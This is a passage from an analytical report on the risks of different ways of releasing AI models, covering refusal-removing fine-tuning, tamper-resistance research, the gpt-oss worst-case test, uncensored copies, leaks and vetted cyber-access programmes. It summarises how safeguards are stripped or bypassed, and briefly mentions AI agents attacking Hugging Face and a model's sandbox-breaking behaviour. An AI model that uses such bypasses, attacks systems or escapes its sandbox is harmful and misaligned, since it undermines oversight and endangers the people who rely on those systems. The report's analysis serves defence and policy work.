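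If the scores are shares of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the unfiltered one (81.0 / 90.5), and it outperformed its predecessor. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, by comparison, filtering reduced the model's score on the stricter test of biological knowledge to the level of guessing.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

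Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, because a mistake in the filter may mean retraining the model from scratch. Removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model would be much more convenient. Methods that attempt this are called unlearning, and circuit breaking is one of them. Tamper-resistant training goes further by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusting the weights until the simulated attack stops working.

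*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents the best-known method of this kind and describes it as the first to withstand the paper's own demanding attacks. The paper covers both refusals and the removal of weapons knowledge, and concludes that progress on the problem is "tractable".

Other researchers then tested the method and got worse results. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) both found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone.

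Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens. The original attacks were probably too weak, as with the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Even changing the fine-tuning settings may defeat a defence against fine-tuning.

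Different teams also use different attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible evaluation and offers a shared set of tests. It reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

An attacker may not have to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried simple, well-known attacks on models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. The success rate rose from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The defences were built on the assumption that an attacker would need to teach the model something harmful, but the model had already learned it in pretraining, so the attacker only needed to get it out. The low end of the range suggests that some of the defences still help, but a developer can't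 count on that result.

#### What resistance costs an attacker

A safeguard that survives many training steps may still provide little security, because steps are cheap. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for roughly 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. That is 34 processor-hours, or $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. An attack of 300 steps would take about one processor-hour and cost $4. Surviving 10,000 steps rather than 300, more than thirty times as many, therefore adds only about $130 and most of a day to the attack. The same attack on a model the size of Inkling would cost far more, though probably still much less than a well-funded group could afford.

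Data may be the greater obstacle, because someone has to collect the material an attacker uses to teach a filtered model the subject. The WMDP questions and documents together cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. A novice with access to experts would have less need for the model.

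This protection has two weaknesses. Only the first attacker has to do the work, because anyone can copy a dataset or a finished model once it is on the internet. The protection also works only if the model lacks the relevant information. An attacker needs no specialist data to remove refusals from an unfiltered model, because the information is already in it.

### The gpt-oss test

If a determined attacker can remove a model's safeguards, a developer deciding whether open release is safe has to assess how dangerous the model would be without them. Testing the model as released isn't enough, since a low score may only reflect its refusal to answer. Before any further training, gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

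OpenAI attacked its own model before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, access to good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's best training methods in a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They first removed the model's refusals, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

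For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For hacking, they gave it 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system. They then compared its performance with that of three other open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

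| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find biological knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Problems with unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
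| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped a lot in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the browser. It hardly helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests. It failed mainly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, and extra training on hacking challenges didn't fix this. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of the software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

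OpenAI published the weights after its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions didn't reach the High level in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Objections to the test

The study clearly improved on testing only the model as released, but a worst-case test is limited by what its testers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the true worst case because their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try to restore the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out. Real attackers can also wait for better methods, since the weights released in August 2025 are still available and anyone can now combine them with better tools and training methods than existed then.

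The absolute scores may be too low, but the comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds. The team maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. This makes the finding of a small added risk more convincing.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the standard could shift because it was tied to OpenAI's internal framework, and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. The second objection needs a small qualification, since SecureBio helped run some of the tests and other outside groups gave feedback. But OpenAI chose the threshold, interpreted the results and made the decision, and it had an interest in releasing the model.

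The more serious problem is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that each new open model scores two points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds very little. After ten releases, the best open model scores 20 points higher, yet no comparison with the previous model gave anyone a reason to stop. Wallace and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. OpenAI did so by comparing gpt-oss with its High threshold. A developer that compares its model only with other open models has no fixed limit of this kind.

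### Open releases since gpt-oss

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety testing before release (Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*). DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Transformer also thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but without published test results, this is a guess.

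*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

In a more recent example, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests of the Inkling model, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. The company also made versions that no longer refuse requests, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

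That conclusion is plausible. In Thinking Machines Lab's own comparison, Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line tasks, while GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, scored 82.7%. An attacker looking for the most capable free model would probably choose something other than Inkling. But the conclusion depends on the baseline set by other developers, including some who publish no tests of this kind. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that failing to advance the frontier is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation could make existing dangers easier to exploit.

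Moonshot set itself a looser limit for Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, which are ahead of open ones and come with classifiers, logs and bans. An open model could therefore match the best closed model, without any of those protections, and still stay within the limit.

Moonshot's published comparison also concerns the model as the company trained it, and the launch coverage mentions no attempt to fine-tune the missing skills back in. Restoring them may be easier than restoring biology skills, because practice challenges and write-ups of software flaws are widely available online, making the cost of data a much smaller obstacle. OpenAI's poor results from fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking offer only limited reassurance. That model lacked the general skills to plan a long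 attack, while Moonshot deliberately kept K3.1 Pro's general coding ability and removed the specialised training that an attacker could try to replace.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals were also easy to bypass. On 9 November 2026, five days after Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. One simple, reusable bypass raised that figure to as much as 99.4%, without any further training.

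## What each form of release changes

Moonshot can train its next model to resist the bypass that worked on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a hosted model with the same weakness could have blocked the technique for every user. The form of release therefore affects how much harm a failed safeguard can do and for how long.

### Five properties of a release

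Reach, the number of people who can use a model, multiplies the effect of any weakness. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to do serious harm and the safeguards stop 99% of those who try. A service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such people, and ten would succeed. A programme with 1,000 users and the same proportion would have about a 1% chance of including even one. Wider reach also increases the benefits, because more doctors, programmers and security staff can use the model.

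A developer that hosts its model can search the logs for misuse, unless a customer has arranged to keep conversations private. Once the weights are public, the developer sees little more than download counts. These are a poor measure of use, because one automated system may download the same files every day and a single download may supply an app with thousands of users.

When someone finds a flaw in a hosted model, the host can patch it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and an attacker will keep using the old one.

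Access to a hosted model can also end, as it did for every user of Fable 5 in June 2026. Shutting down a service prevents new answers but doesn't erase the ones people have saved. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own download page and ask other sites to delete theirs, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

The last property is whether users can alter the model, as fine-tuning customers and anyone with the weights can.

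| Form of release | Reach | Can the developer observe use? | Can it patch a flaw? | Can it withdraw access? | Can users alter the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the developer's own systems | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes | Yes | Only authorised staff |
| Vetted users, hosted | Approved people and organisations | Usually, depending on the agreement | Yes | Yes, for one user or all | Usually not |
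| Public API | Anyone with an account, and users of apps built on the API | Yes, but an app can hide who its users are | Yes | Yes, for one account or all | No |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers who pay for training | Yes, including the training data | Yes, but each customer's copy may need its own check | Yes | Yes, within the host's limits |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware or a company to host the model | No | Only for people who install the new version | No | Yes, without limits |

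Opening a vetted programme to the public mainly increases the number of people who can use the model. Publishing the weights immediately ends the developer's ability to observe use, patch the model reliably or withdraw it, and lets users alter the model freely. Because these losses are permanent, a developer that is unsure about a model's risks learns more by starting with a hosted release.

### From staged release to access

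OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 gradually, publishing four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI found little misuse, and other groups built similar models in the meantime. When it published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It kept to its plan anyway so that later developers would have a test case.

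Staged release only helps if misuse appears between releases, and if misuse of a weaker model is a reasonable guide to misuse of a stronger one. Each release was also permanent, so OpenAI could have cancelled the next model size but couldn't have recalled one it had already released.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and other components. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. The staged level fits awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the others describe what people can get. Solaiman also found that developers tended to keep their more powerful language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open.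 Size is no longer a good guide to openness, since anyone can download Inkling, which is far larger.

A scale like this describes what a developer makes available, which can differ a lot from what people can use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that "open versus closed" hides practical differences in cost, ease of use and usefulness. In early 2025, running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight graphics processors, costing about $200,000 in total, plus the servers to hold them. Hosting companies charged $16 per million output tokens for the same model. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, $200,000 would have bought 12.5 billion tokens, far more than most people need.

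Ordinary computers can't run a large open-weight model, so many users reach it through a host, which can check accounts and filter answers much as the developer of a closed model would. An attacker can avoid those checks by renting machines by the hour, but then has to set up the model. By contrast, a closed model with a free, simple chat page may reach far more novices, including malicious ones. Solaiman and colleagues make this point about interfaces generally, whether or not the weights are public. Small models can run on an ordinary computer, with no host to apply such checks.

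### Who passes the model on

After the developer chooses a form of release, the developer or someone else chooses the channels through which people get the model. Each additional company between the developer and the user may be able to add a safeguard, but it can also make misuse harder for the developer to see.

Cloud companies resell access to other companies' models. Solaiman and colleagues list GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as available through both their developers' APIs and those of other companies. If the model runs on the reseller's machines, its trained refusals come with the weights, but someone has to install the classifiers separately. The contract determines whether the developer, the reseller or both can read the traffic. A person banned by the developer could open an account with the reseller unless the two companies share information about bans. A patch has to reach every reseller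 before the flaw is closed, so a developer that sells through four clouds may have five systems to update.

When an app is built on an API, the app's owner knows its users and can filter their requests, but the model's developer may see all the traffic under a single account. If one user misuses the model, banning that account cuts off all the app's other users too. It is better for the app to send an anonymous identifier for the user with each request, so that the developer can link one person's requests and tell the app's owner which user to investigate. This doesn't help if the app's owner is the attacker.

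Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can require an account before a download, remove models that break their rules, and count downloads. They don't see what people do with a model afterwards, so they usually learn of misuse from other people's reports. But Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that run models on the site itself, where filtering is possible. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit that began in June 2026, found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the image-editing Spaces it examined. It also found virtually no safeguards against using the apps to make sexual images of people without their consent, which Hugging Face's policies prohibit.

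Somebody who downloads a model and runs it privately is the only person who can apply a safeguard, and probably the only one who knows of any misuse. The developer may first hear of misuse from a victim or the police, if anyone can tell which model was involved.

### Copies with the safeguards removed

Open-weight models also spread through people who alter them and people who repackage the altered versions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. Compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. Only 24% of those who produced the altered models also repackage models.

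The average is a little misleading because some producers are much more popular than others. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

Even two copies make a model hard to remove. Suppose a hosting site has an independent 80% chance of finding and deleting each repository (a page that holds a model's files) that it wants to remove. A model with one original and two copies disappears from the site only if the site finds all three, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Nearly half of these models would still be available there, before counting copies on other sites and personal computers. A site could do much better by searching for copies of each model it deletes, because the deletions would no longer be independent.

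Repackaging is also concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against these accounts would affect far more copies than acting against the original producers, 61% of whom have published only one such model. But one of the three accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, and 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models remain elsewhere. The study gives no count of these, so it is unclear how much the disappearance reduced supply.

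In late 2025, a free tool let people remove a model's safeguards with a single command. Producers had published about 89 original models with safeguards removed each month before then, and they published about 338 a month afterwards. The number of apps built on such models had started to rise several months earlier. Developers created about 30 of these apps a month on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

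10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a user's own computer. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the apps, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This supports the argument by Solaiman and colleagues that ease of use matters as well as availability. The timing alone is weak evidence, though, because small models were also improving at the same time.

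10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 apps (25%) as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. Another 2025 study, which 10a Labs cites, found that models with their safeguards removed complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

All the counts by 10a Labs are estimates, because a language model sorted the repositories in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand to measure its errors. The study also counts repositories rather than distinct models. It covers only Hugging Face and public code on GitHub, so it misses private use and other hosting sites, including the Chinese site ModelScope.

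### Leaks and theft

A developer can lose control of a model without choosing to publish it. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and government organisations. On 3 March, about a week after Meta started taking requests, somebody posted the model on the forum 4chan (Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). The post used a torrent, in which people who download a file also share it with others, so there is no central server to shut down. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could then download and alter the model.

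Meta vetted the recipients but gave them the files, so its control depended on every recipient keeping them secret. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 92% (1 − 0.995^500). If the same 500 people used a hosted model instead, the developer could close any account that someone had shared. Staged release is also vulnerable to leaks. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

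A developer that hosts a model can cut off users and may be able to observe misuse, but it may still miss it. In April 2026, members of a private Discord group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. One member worked for a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that the group had used the model regularly and that Anthropic found no evidence of access beyond one vendor's systems. As far as anyone has reported, the group did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, so it is unclear whether its own monitoring had detected the group.

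Stealing the weights would be far more serious. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running a comparable model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would pay only the running costs and could use the model as freely as if the developer had published it.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They defined five levels of security to match five levels of attacker ability. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can resist amateurs, level 3 is meant to resist organised criminals and malicious insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target for a state. The speaker guesses that most leading developers are finishing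 level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that some may be starting on level 4, but stresses that no public information confirms this.

If that is roughly right, a developer may have strong protection against jailbreaks and still be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its weights. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be infeasible for the three weaker groups of attackers but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Its experts disagreed considerably about what these stronger attackers can do, but broadly agreed that insiders are a serious threat at any level.

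Distribution can also increase the risk of theft. RAND's list includes less secure copies of sensitive data and vendors with access to information. A developer that lets several cloud companies run its model has more places to protect, even though customers see the same hosted service. Because one successful theft is enough, the chance of losing the weights also grows for as long as they are worth stealing. If the chance were 5% a year, a developer would have about a 14% chance of losing them within three years (1 − 0.95^3).

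Even if a company protects its model weights, attackers might steal the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of theft. These techniques are harder to contain than a weights file of several terabytes because employees can reveal them in conversation. For the two highest levels of protection, companies might need isolated facilities, limits on researchers' travel and government help. These measures would make it harder for researchers to work together, and a company competing to build the next model may be unwilling to accept that.

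### Why developers release widely

Wider release has benefits, some of which depend on people having the weights. These benefits weigh against keeping every model closed, even though there are many ways to lose control of a model.

Outside researchers can test a hosted model's answers, but they usually need the weights to study how it works internally. Much of the research on tamper resistance and harmful fine-tuning used open-weight models. Without such models, the public would depend more on what developers chose to report about their own safeguards. A hosted model can also change without notice, while a downloaded model stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment on it years later.

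Privacy matters most to organisations with sensitive data. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse the attackers' commands and code. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that hosted models refused to help because their guardrails, in Hugging Face's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this kept the attackers' data, and the login credentials mentioned in it, from leaving the company's systems.

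The absence of filters would have helped an attacker just as much. A hosted model might also have worked if the provider had already approved Hugging Face for security work, but Hugging Face would then have had to send the data outside the company.

Public weights also make the market more competitive. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, and a small business can adapt it without training one from scratch. Solaiman considers the concentration of power in a few wealthy companies one of the main arguments for giving others access. Public weights only partly reduce that concentration, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model or buy the machines to run it.

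Businesses also want to avoid depending on a single supplier. When Fable 5 went offline, companies that had built software around it lost access, whereas a company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected. Arranging access to a second hosted model gives a business some of this security, but another government order or a change in prices could affect that model too. A developer that can withdraw a model can protect the public from a dangerous bypass, but withdrawing it also suddenly cuts off every honest customer, so the developer can't fully protect against both.

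## Limited access for vetted users

A developer that hosts a model also chooses who can use it. In a restricted release, the developer either limits access to people and organisations it has checked, or lets them use the model with fewer safeguards than everyone else. This helps with the dual-use problem, because a passport, a company registration and a record of past security work give the developer some idea of who sent a request.

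### Project Glasswing and the head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't plan to make it generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

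A model that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Until then, the partners could repair flaws that few attackers could find.

The head start has to last until users install the patch. If it takes two months to confirm and patch a flaw, and most users need another four to install the patch, a six-month head start would be long enough only for flaws found on the first day, while a twelve-month head start would be long enough for any found in the first six months. Faster patching has the same effect as a longer head start, and Anthropic considers patching the bottleneck, along with verifying flaws and reporting them to the software's maintainers.

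The June expansion added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new organisations are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where an attacker compromising their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### One model, two products

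In the same June post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to give the public this level of cyber capability and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. It could probably do so because of the large classifier margin, since a classifier that is allowed to block most security work doesn't have to be very precise.

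Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had access to Mythos Preview. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, vetting limits access to the dangerous capabilities only as long as Fable's classifiers hold. Someone who bypassed those classifiers completely would get roughly the same capabilities as the partners, without being vetted.

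Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, a less restricted model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Much of the benefit of vetted access is therefore permission to use abilities that more widely available models already have.

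In August, Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. In Claude Security, a scanning product for customers on the Enterprise plan, Mythos 5 searches the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it to write an exploit.

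This removes much of the risk, though a list of flaws also helps attackers. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code and submit it as their own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that an attack requires both finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it. A dishonest customer would get help finding the flaw but would need another tool, or a skilled person, to develop the exploit.

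### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, far more than Project Glasswing.

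At first, the programme's special models mainly refused less and had little extra ability. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. That had changed by 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the company says this model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. A person who bypassed every safeguard on Astra would still lack some of the abilities vetted customers have, which isn't true of Fable and Mythos.

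The programme is now part of a product range called Daybreak and has two tiers. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* describes one as being for defensive work and the other for going "on offense". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, keeps its standard safeguards for most users in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. According to its guide to the tiers, OpenAI loosens them only for organisations approved for Daybreak Red. Anthropic reorganised its own scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, into three tiers on 6 October and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest.

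| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The same models, for a wider range of work |
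| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same models, for the widest range of work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

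### From application to first request

Individuals applying to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants must describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. It has no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

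Offensive work requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue. A smaller firm that has neither must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

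OpenAI uses an outside identity-checking company, Persona, for both kinds of applicant. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona first checks the business, then OpenAI reviews whether the business is eligible and suitable. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

Approval loosens safeguards for only part of an organisation. At most larger customers, an administrator has to assign access to particular people or projects. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, and users of its coding tool Codex who sign in through ChatGPT must turn them on before sending a request. OpenAI's programme covers internal work only, while Anthropic requires separate approval for services to outside customers. Without these rules on outside use, a vetted company could build a chatbot that gives the public access to a model with reduced safeguards.

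Some requests remain off limits even to vetted users. In May, OpenAI's approved users could analyse malware and reverse-engineer programs, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Its cyber programme doesn't affect its biology safeguards, which have a separate verification scheme for researchers.

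Vetted users usually have to accept more monitoring in exchange for access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the model without any retention. This makes sense for a bank that can't share its code, but it leaves Anthropic with fewer records to investigate if one of these accounts is misused.

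Vetted users can lose access quickly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its two higher tiers have default limits of 75 and 25 users, and an API customer that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. OpenAI can revoke an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security.

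### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that the software's maintainers had since patched:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it;
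- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times;
- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Outsiders can check these examples because the patches are public, but the larger totals are harder to check. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, but the announcement did not include how many of them had been fixed. If the partners together fixed 200 a week and found nothing new, clearing the list would still take at least 50 weeks, which is most of the longest head start Anthropic expected.

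Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", according to Help Net Security. He added that Mythos 5.2 had still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence that a defender used the access, although Mozilla is a partner and the quotation appeared with Anthropic's launch. The doubling also means that a head start with one model doesn't give lasting protection, because a defender who had fixed everything the earlier model found would still have had flaws that a better model could find.

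OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber come mostly from its own researchers, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what vetted users do with it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were new.

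Accounts of the repairs differ. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, writes that the owners patched all the reported flaws. International Business Times Australia says only that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that independent verification is limited. A maintainer still has to review a proposed patch, and users then have to install it.

The Linux search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. That is cheap for a company protecting millions of computers, and a well-funded criminal group with access to the model could afford it too.

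Outside evidence supports the claim that these models are unusually capable. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The benefit of the head start is much less certain. Measuring it requires knowing how many flaws defenders had patched on most machines before attackers discovered them, but the companies count discoveries and proposed fixes instead.

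### Where vetting can fail

Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations by June. If each gave access to 25 people, which is now the default limit for Specialized Access, 5,000 people could use the model. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of an account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in a year is then 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. A developer running a programme of this size should expect some unauthorised use and prepare to detect it.

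One documented case, the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview, happened almost immediately and involved someone who worked for a contractor. Even if a partner's own staff are trustworthy, its suppliers may also have access. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its current rules by telling organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for access itself.

Both companies have tightened their protections against stolen credentials. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to own a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, which software uses as passwords, at least every seven days. Someone who steals a key at a random point in a seven-day period could use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access customers can no longer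 use long-lived keys.

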